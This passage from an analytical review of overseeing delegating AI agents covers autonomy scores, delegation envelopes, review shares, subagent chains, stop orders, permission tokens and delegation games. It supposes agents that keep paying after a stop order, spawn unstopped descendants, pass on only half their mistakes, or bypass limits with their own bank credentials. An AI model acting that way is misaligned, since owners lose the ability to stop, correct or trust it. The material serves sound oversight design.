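| P | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Q | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.22 |

P and Q have the same average score, 0.6, although nobody can stop P. Giving override half of the total weight lowers P's score to 0.45 and leaves Q's at 0.6. But with a weight of w on override, an agent that nobody can stop can still score as high as 1 − w if it has perfect scores on the other two parameters. At a weight of one half, that agent would score 0.5 and rank above an agent that scores 0.45 on all three.

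Multiplying the three numbers gives zero if any one of them is zero, so high scores on the others can't hide it. Multiplication also matches the earlier calculation, in which the owner's gain depended on the product of what she could recognise and what she could stop. But an agent that asks before every action has zero autonomy, so its product is also zero, even if she can see everything it does and stop it at once. Such an agent may be slow, but it is hardly as bad as P.

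Neither formula determines whether autonomy should count as a benefit or a risk. A buyer may want more autonomy, while a regulator may want less. If autonomy counts against an agent, so that 0.9 becomes 0.1, P's average drops to 0.33 and Q's to 0.53. The assessor also needs scores that can meaningfully be used in arithmetic, which rules out grades that only rank agents.

A three-part profile avoids these choices by reporting each parameter separately, in its own units. One agent might make 90% of its calls without approval, stop within a second in 97% of trials, and log 75% of its calls. Another might have figures of 80%, 99% and 60%. Neither is better on all three, so the profile doesn't rank them, and a buyer has to decide what matters to her. She might reject any agent that stops in fewer than 95% of trials or logs fewer than 70% of its calls, then choose the most autonomous of the rest.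 That rule selects the first agent, because the second logs too few of its calls to qualify, however autonomous it is.

The profile should also separate types of action. Otherwise, an agent that logs all of its reads and none of its payments could look better than one that does the opposite.

### Autonomy that depends on the action

Minimum requirements like the buyer's suggest a third approach, in which override and observability help determine how much autonomy an agent may have. In *Toward a Science of Intent*, Armesto and Kolb (2026) propose a delegation envelope, the set of actions an agent may take without further approval. An action is inside the envelope if it is what the principal asked for, it rests on acceptable evidence, it follows a permitted method, and the agent has the authority to take it. The agent must ask about actions at the boundary, and for actions outside the envelope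 it must pass the decision to someone else or do nothing.

In practice an agent may not be sure that an action meets all four conditions. The envelope therefore has a second form:

the agent may take action a if P(all four conditions hold) ≥ α(R(a))

R(a) is the severity of the action, and α is a threshold that rises, or at least never falls, as severity increases.

In one example, an agent rebooks a business trip. It may act alone if the flight is domestic, the cabin is the same, the extra cost is no more than 200 dollars and the seat information is less than 15 minutes old. It can place a hold on a fare because it can release the hold later, and the firm keeps the logs for 365 days. The agent's autonomy thus depends on override and observability, and a lack of either can rule out an action, whatever the agent's other merits.

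Armesto and Kolb don't say how to choose the thresholds, but a principal can derive them by comparing the expected loss with the cost of asking. If an unauthorised payment loses L euros and asking the owner costs c euros, the threshold is

α = 1 − c / L

If asking costs 2 euros, the confidence an agent needs to act without asking is 95% for a possible loss of 40 euros, 99.5% for 400 euros and 99.95% for 4,000 euros. An agent that is 97% sure may act without asking only when the possible loss is 40 euros.

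The highest threshold is the hardest to test. A tester would need about 6,000 large payments without an error to establish with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 2,000 is unauthorised. The agent's own estimate of 99.95% can't replace this evidence. Requiring approval for every large payment may be simpler.

An envelope also has to cover sequences of actions. If the invoice agent may make any payment below 200 euros without approval, it can spend 1,900 euros in ten payments of 190. Armesto and Kolb therefore add conditions on the whole sequence, including its cumulative risk. They also note that a firm may allow someone to draft payments and to approve them, but not both in the same transaction.

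One proposal is to measure the size of the envelope of permitted actions, as a share of all possible actions, and its stability when someone rewords the rules. For example, if two wordings each permit 80 actions, but only 70 are on both lists, the lists cover 90 actions and disagree on 20. The stability is 1 − 20/90, or about 0.78, so the agent's autonomy depends quite heavily on phrasing. Testers would also count unnecessary requests for approval as well as unauthorised actions, because an agent that asks about everything never exceeds its authority.

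A rule requiring every action to be logged would bar the invoice agent's subagent from reading documents, since its reads aren't logged. That seems too strict for harmless work. The owner could make the logging and reversal requirements depend on severity as well, allowing unlogged reads but never an unlogged payment.

Armesto and Kolb present a conceptual framework without new data. Both are executives at a company whose products they use as examples. They expect an envelope's size, stability and compliance to predict success in deployment better than the accuracy of an agent's answers, but nobody has tested this.

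### How much review an agent needs

The envelope decides which actions an agent may take. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, asks how much work a firm can delegate when it can review only some of the results. The model distinguishes raw competence, the share of results that are right before correction, from delivered quality, the share that are right afterwards. If a reviewer checks everything and catches a share c of the errors, then

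delivered quality = raw competence + (1 − raw competence) × c

Effective human correction can make it harder to see how good an agent is. Suppose an agent gets two-thirds of its tasks right and the reviewer corrects 70% of the errors. Delivered quality is 0.667 + 0.333 × 0.7, or 90%. Azevedo calls the ratio of delivered quality to raw competence, here 1.35, the masking index. An owner who sees only the finished accounts might think the agent is right 90% of the time and stop reviewing its work, after which a third of the results would be wrong. The model therefore caps autonomy according to raw competence, so the firm has to record results both before and after correction.

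The model also gives the smallest share of results that someone must review to reach a target:

review share = (target − raw competence) / ((1 − raw competence) × c)

With a target of 80%, raw competence of 55% and a catch rate of 65%, the firm must review about 85% of the results. For a target of 90%, the formula gives 120%, which is impossible because reviewing everything would raise quality only to 84%. To reach 90%, the firm would need a better agent, a better reviewer or a different division of the work.

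A further formula estimates how long a system can run before its quality falls below the target:

autonomy time = (achievable quality − target − loss from complexity) / rate of decline

In a reconstructed software-delivery process, the achievable quality is about 0.86, the target 0.75 and the loss from complexity 0.046. That leaves a buffer of 0.064. If quality falls by 0.012 per unit of time, the buffer lasts about 5.3 units. This duration resembles neglect time, but it depends on the reviewer as well as the agent.

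The rule for dividing work between types of task is less convincing. Azevedo calculates the share of each type to delegate from raw competence σ, in proportion to σ√(σ(1 − σ)), up to the cap. The share is highest for tasks the agent gets right 75% of the time, and less than a third as large for tasks it gets right 99% of the time. Azevedo explains that review rarely finds errors in the agent's strongest work, which is a good reason to review that work less, but not to delegate less of it.

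Several assumptions limit the other results too. The model counts every outcome as either right or wrong, so a misspelt name matters as much as a lost payment. It assumes that every caught error is corrected, which is true of a ledger edit but not of a payment the bank has already made. It also assumes that the agent doesn't adapt to the reviewer and that the reviewer's catch rate never changes. Bainbridge's argument about people who monitor reliable machines gives reason to doubt that the catch rate is constant. If it fell from 70% to 50% in the first example, delivered quality would drop from 90% to 83% with no change in the agent.

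Azevedo tested the formulas mainly in simulations built on the same assumptions, and the software-delivery example is a reconstruction covering 2,400 items. In one simulation, quality rose from 0.545 to 0.579 when work was sent to the right reviewer and uncertain results were checked first. However, the main experiments didn't compare the model with strong alternatives, such as the rules of thumb that software testers already use. The simulations confirmed that doubling the rate of decline halves the autonomy time, but the formula overestimated the times by about 20%. If its estimate for the software process is off by the same amount, that process would need attention after about 4.4 units of time instead of 5.3.

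## When agents delegate to other agents

An agent may delegate parts of its task to other agents, which may delegate further. Suppose the owner of the small firm replaces her invoice agent's single subagent with a chain. She instructs the invoice agent, which instructs a ledger agent, which instructs a payment agent. Each of the three links can change how much she learns, how much she decides and what she can stop.

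### What reaches the owner

In the simplest arrangement, each agent reports only to whoever instructed it. If each link passes on 90% of what happened, the share that reaches the owner is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729

or about 73%. With ten such links it would be 35%. For 90% to reach her through three links, each would have to pass on about 96.5%.

The multiplication assumes that the losses are independent. If they aren't, the true share could lie anywhere between 70% and 90%.

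The figure also gives every event equal weight. Suppose 5 of 100 events are mistakes, and each agent reports all the routine events but only half of the mistakes it learns of. The owner then hears about nearly 96% of the events but only 12.5% of the mistakes. Testers should therefore count mistakes separately.

A shared log avoids these losses. If all three agents write directly to a log that the owner can read, their records don't have to pass from agent to agent, and she can measure trace coverage as she would for one agent. But when the agents belong to different companies, a company may not want its client to know who its suppliers are. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) propose signed reports for such cases in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework from Google DeepMind. If A delegates to B, and B delegates to C, B checks C's work and sends A a signed summary, such as a quality score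 and the computing time used. A monitors how well B monitors C, instead of monitoring C itself. The signature establishes who wrote the summary, but not whether it is true, so Tomašev and colleagues want a trusted third party to certify B's checking methods.

Questions also have to pass up the chain to reach the owner. Suppose each agent refers 20% of its own decisions to the party above it, and passes on 20% of the questions it receives from below. If a tester looks only at the ledger agent and the payment agent, the payment agent's coverage (the share of decisions it makes without asking) is 80%. But only 0.2³, or 0.8%, of its decisions reach the owner, so its coverage measured against the owner is 99.2%. A developer who tests the agents in pairs could easily miss that the owner hardly supervises the payment agent.

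### Stopping every descendant

A stop order has to reach every agent that is still working, including those the owner doesn't know about. For this reason, Carey and Everitt count an agent as shut down only when its subagents have shut down too.

Most large tasks branch, which makes this harder. Suppose the invoice agent starts three agents and each of them starts three more, making 12 descendants. If each link delivers a stop order 99% of the time, independently of the others, all 12 receive it about 89% of the time (0.99¹²). At 90% per link, the figure drops to 28%. Even one agent that misses the order can keep paying bills and start new agents.

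It also matters which agent halts first. If the ledger agent halts before passing on the order, the payment agent keeps working, with no running agent above it to stop it. The ledger agent should instead stop creating new agents, pass on the order, wait for the agents below it to confirm, and only then halt. But relaying the order takes time. At two seconds per link, the order takes six seconds to reach the payment agent, which could make three more payments in that time if it makes one every two seconds.

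The harness could instead keep a list of all running agents and stop each one directly, so no order has to cross more than one link. Tomašev and colleagues note that a central coordinator is a single point of failure and becomes a bottleneck when it has too many agents to handle.

### Instructions that nobody questions

Agents can distort an instruction as they pass it down, even if none of them disobeys. The owner asks the invoice agent to settle what the firm owes by Friday. The invoice agent tells the ledger agent to clear all open bills, and the payment agent pays one that the owner is disputing.

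Tomašev and colleagues explain this danger with the "zone of indifference", a term from organisational research for the range of instructions people follow without thinking critically about them. They write that safety training and system instructions set the limits of this zone in current AI systems, and that the model complies with any request that doesn't clearly violate them. A long chain of such agents can pass along a request that breaks no rule but is wrong in context. The researchers want agents to recognise ambiguous requests and either challenge them or ask a person.

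One could measure the zone by giving the invoice agent doubtful instructions and counting how many reach the payment agent unchallenged. If each of the three agents independently questions 30% of the instructions, about 34% (0.7³) get through. But if all three run on the same model, they may overlook the same problems, and up to 70% could get through. Tomašev and colleagues list dependence on a few underlying models among the risks to the whole system. They want agents to ask for verification more often only when the stakes or the uncertainty are high, because people tire of constant requests.

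The number of agents a person can supervise is also limited. In management research, a manager's span of control is the number of workers they can manage effectively. For AI agents, Tomašev and colleagues ask how many an expert can reliably oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors. They give no number, because the answer depends on the goal, the field and how much reliability matters.

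Span of control resembles fan-out, the number of robots one person has time to manage, but it also depends on how many errors are acceptable. The owner could measure hers by planting mistakes in the agents' work as she adds more agents. If she catches 90% of the mistakes with two agents, 80% with five and 55% with ten, and she wants to catch at least 80%, her span is probably not much more than five.

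A hierarchy can contain far more agents than anyone in it can oversee directly. If the owner oversees five agents, each of these oversees five others, and each of those oversees five more, there are 155 agents. She directly oversees about 3% of them. For the other 150, she depends on how well agents supervise one another.

In a chain of delegation, it may be unclear who is answerable for a mistake at the bottom. Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", points in the chain where an agent must either accept full liability for everything below it or halt and ask the human principal to renew its authority. Since software can't pay damages, a company would presumably have to accept the liability on the agent's behalf.

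Tomašev and colleagues don't test these proposals on working agents, and they describe their suggested changes to existing software protocols as illustrative.

### Permissions that narrow at each step

Limits on the invoice agent don't automatically apply to the agents it delegates to. Suppose the owner lets it pay bills of up to 200 euros without asking her, but the payment agent logs in to the bank with its own credentials, which have no limit. The payment agent could then send 4,000 euros without the invoice agent breaking its rule. The owner's limit protects her only if it also applies to the payment agent.

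Copying a limit isn't always enough. If the invoice agent may spend 1,000 euros a day and gives the same limit to five other agents, those five can spend 5,000 euros a day between them. The invoice agent has to divide the 1,000 euros among them or make them draw on a shared budget.

To limit discretion, permissions also have to be as narrow as the task. The owner may specify a task completely, as in "Pay invoice 1182 today," but the invoice agent may pass it to the payment agent as "Settle this supplier's account." If the payment agent inherits permission to pay only invoice 1182, it can't pay the supplier's other invoices. If it inherits general permission to pay bills below 200 euros, it can choose among dozens of them, and the owner's precise instruction no longer limits which ones it pays.

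Tomašev and colleagues want each agent to pass on only the permissions that the next agent needs for its part of the task. They propose "Delegation Capability Tokens", digital passes that each agent in the chain can restrict further. For example, a token might give read-only access to one project's folder in a firm's online files, and the next agent could narrow this to a single file. They also propose rules on which permissions an agent may grant to others, because an agent that can safely use a bank account may still be a poor judge of who else should use it. If monitoring software flags suspicious behaviour, the system would cancel the active tokens throughout the chain.

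Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, work out a system of this kind in more detail. They object that OAuth, the usual standard for letting one program act for a user of another, fixes the contents of a token when it issues it, so the token can't adapt to later changes. Their system instead checks an agent's authority each time it requests access. The agent must meet two main conditions:

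- A chain of delegations leads to it from a user who is allowed to access the resource.
- It has an active session in a part of the organisation's work that covers the resource.

In one example, Bob delegates to an agent for one hour, and the agent has a session in the engineering department's area. It can view a folder there because Bob can. It loses access when the hour ends or when someone removes its session from that area. Other conditions can require a particular location or approval by several people, or limit the number of onward delegations. A limit of zero means the agent can't delegate at all.

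This makes revoking authority easier than stopping a running agent. When Bob withdraws his delegation, every agent below the first one also loses its chain back to him. Nobody has to contact these agents, because each is refused access at its next request, even if nobody remembers starting it. A stop order for 12 descendants, however, had to cross 12 links successfully.

Revocation still has gaps. If a colleague with the same access as Bob has also delegated to one of the lower agents, that agent keeps its access through her. A payment already in progress may go through, and an agent keeps any document it has copied. The system also can't block actions that bypass its checks, such as a payment by an agent that has its own bank password.

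The system also doesn't fully guarantee that permissions narrow with each delegation. Ibrahim and Li leave each organisation to define what counts as a narrower scope. In their basic scheme, a lower agent's access depends on the user's rights and on where the agent's own session is. If that session is in a broader area than the session of the agent above it, the lower agent can access more than the higher one, but never more than the user.

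Ibrahim and Li give formal proofs for the system and measure how much computing time it adds on large synthetic sets of permissions. This is more evidence than a design alone provides, but it only addresses whether the checks are correct and fast, not whether agents can still get their work done under such limits or whether people will set the limits well.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a digital credential that links an agent to a responsible human owner and states what the agent may do and for how long. In one example, an agent may make trades of up to 50,000 dollars during 2025. The paper includes a proof that such time limits hold under its assumptions. But expiry is a poor substitute for revocation, because an owner who discovers a fault in March would have to wait nine months for the credential to expire.

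The owner could test her own chain without any of these systems. She could plant 50 mistakes in the payment agent's work and count how many she hears about. She could withdraw that agent's authority halfway through a run and count any payments it makes afterward. She could also check whether the invoice agent can grant another agent permission to pay 500 euros when its own limit is 200.

### Agents that work for different people

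The three agents in the chain all work for the owner, but agents also deal with agents that work for other people. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) use game theory to study this situation in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*. In their model, each principal delegates to one agent, and only the agents act. Each outcome has one set of payoffs for the agents' goals and another for what the principals want.

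"Control" here means the degree to which an agent acts in line with its principal's preferences, whether or not the principal could override it. Sourbut and colleagues divide control into alignment, which is how similar the agent's preferences are to the principal's, and capability, which is how well the agent pursues its own preferences.

alignment = 1 − ½ × (distance between the normalised utilities of principal and agent)

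capability = 1 − ε

A utility is a number that represents how much someone values an outcome. Normalising shifts and rescales these numbers so that identical preferences get identical numbers, just as you would convert Fahrenheit to Celsius before comparing two temperatures. An alignment of 1 means identical preferences, and 0 means exactly opposite ones.

In the second formula, ε is the utility the agent loses by not giving its best available response to what the others do, as a share of the gap between its best and worst responses. If the worst response is worth 2 and the best is worth 3, an agent that averages 2.7 has an ε of 0.3 and a capability of 0.7.

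The running example has two self-driving cars that each choose between a motorway and a beachfront road. A car gets a payoff of 6 for the motorway and 2 for the beachfront. If both cars choose the same road, congestion reduces each car's payoff by 3 on the motorway or 2 on the beachfront. The passengers value the outcomes differently.

| Car 1's route | Car 2's route | Car 1 | Car 2 | Passenger 1 | Passenger 2 |
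|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | Motorway | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Motorway | Beachfront | 6 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Beachfront | Motorway | 2 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Beachfront | Beachfront | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The best average the cars can achieve is 4, when they take different roads. The ideal average is 6, but that would require each car to have the motorway to itself. Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so if both are fully capable and don't cooperate, they both take it and average only 3.

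To calculate alignment, Sourbut and colleagues shift each set of payoffs so that the middle of its range is zero, then divide by the largest remaining value. In the order of the table, car 1's utilities become 0, 1, −⅓ and −1, and its passenger's become −1, 0, 1 and 0. In this simplified version, the distance is the largest difference between the two lists, which is 4/3, in the third row. Alignment is 1 minus half the distance, so car 1's alignment is 1 − ½ × 4/3, or 1/3. Car 2's alignment is 5/6.

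The passengers disagree about some outcomes but agree on the best one. If car 1 takes the beachfront and car 2 the motorway, passengers 1 and 2 get 4 and 6, the most that either can get. If both cars take the motorway, they get 2 and 3. Passenger 2 loses more than passenger 1, although her car is capable and well aligned, because the other passenger's car is also on the motorway. A principal therefore can't tell how well she will do by testing only her own agent.

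Better control of car 1 would help here, but in other games even perfect control of every agent isn't enough. Sourbut and colleagues prove this with a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the agents of two firms each decide whether to share delivery data. If both share it, each firm gains 99 euros. If both withhold it, each gains 1 euro. If only one withholds it, that firm gains 100 euros and the other gains nothing. Each agent has exactly the same preferences as its firm and always chooses its best response. Withholding pays 1 euro more whatever the other agent does, so both withhold, and each firm gets 1 euro instead of 99.

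The firms lose 98% of the range between the worst and the ideal average payoff. With different payoffs, the loss can be arbitrarily close to 100%, even when principals have perfect control over their agents. This can also happen when preferences are nearly identical. In another game, the two sides' payoffs are almost the same in every outcome, but each side gains a little by undercutting the other, and they end up with almost nothing.

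Sourbut and colleagues therefore add two measures for the agents as a group. Collective alignment is how close each agent's preferences are to the welfare of the whole group. Collective capability is the share of the gap between welfare in the worst equilibrium and the best achievable welfare that the agents can close by cooperating. In an equilibrium, no agent can do better by changing only its own choice. For the cars, those two welfare levels are 3 and 4, so a collective capability of 0.5 guarantees an average of at least 3.5. Any of the four measures can change without the others changing, so good control does not show that the agents cooperate well.

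The principals can fall short of their highest total payoff even if every agent is fully capable and perfectly aligned with its own principal and all the agents cooperate perfectly. Car 1's payoffs vary by 6 points and its passenger's by only 2, so a compromise that looks fair based on the cars' total payoff may be bad for the passengers.

Agents in the model don't delegate, but we can apply its alignment measure to each link of a chain if everyone's preferences cover the same outcomes. The distance from the owner to the payment agent can't exceed the sum of the distances along the links. If each of the three links has an alignment of 0.9, each distance is 0.2 and the sum is 0.6, so the owner's alignment with the payment agent is at least 0.7. It may be higher, since one agent's deviation can cancel another's. If each link has an alignment of 0.6, the payment agent's preferences could be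 the opposite of the owner's.

### Estimating control from limited data

Sourbut and colleagues tested their theory on randomly generated games. In one set of simulations, with about ten outcomes per game, they varied each of the four measures in turn, holding the others at 0.9. The principals' average welfare rose with each measure. Alignment mattered more than capability, which they attribute to coordination being easy in small games.

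They then tried to estimate the measures from samples of outcomes in 100 random games of various sizes, the largest with about 10,000 outcomes. Alignment was far easier to estimate than capability, because it only requires comparing the agent's payoffs with the principal's in the outcomes that occurred. Capability also depends on outcomes the agent could have achieved, which may never occur. Watching agents work together doesn't show how well each would do alone, or the reverse, so the method requires observations of both.

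Even then, the estimate gives only an upper limit on capability. Suppose an agent earns between 60 and 90 euros over repeated runs of the same task under the same conditions. The estimate divides the lowest figure by the highest, so the agent's capability is at most 60/90, or 0.67. If the lowest possible earnings were 50 euros, its true capability in its weakest run was (60 − 50) / (90 − 50), or 0.25.

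The simulations also supplied the exact payoffs of both agents and principals in each sampled outcome, which nobody has for a real agent. A firm can ask its owner what she prefers, but a language model's log contains no list of utilities, so an evaluator would have to infer the agent's preferences from its choices. A bad choice can result from different preferences or from poor capability. If the payment agent pays a disputed bill, it may have put prompt payment ahead of the owner's objection, or it may have failed to recognise that the bill was in dispute. Sourbut and colleagues say that practical use will require better methods of inferring these measures from data.
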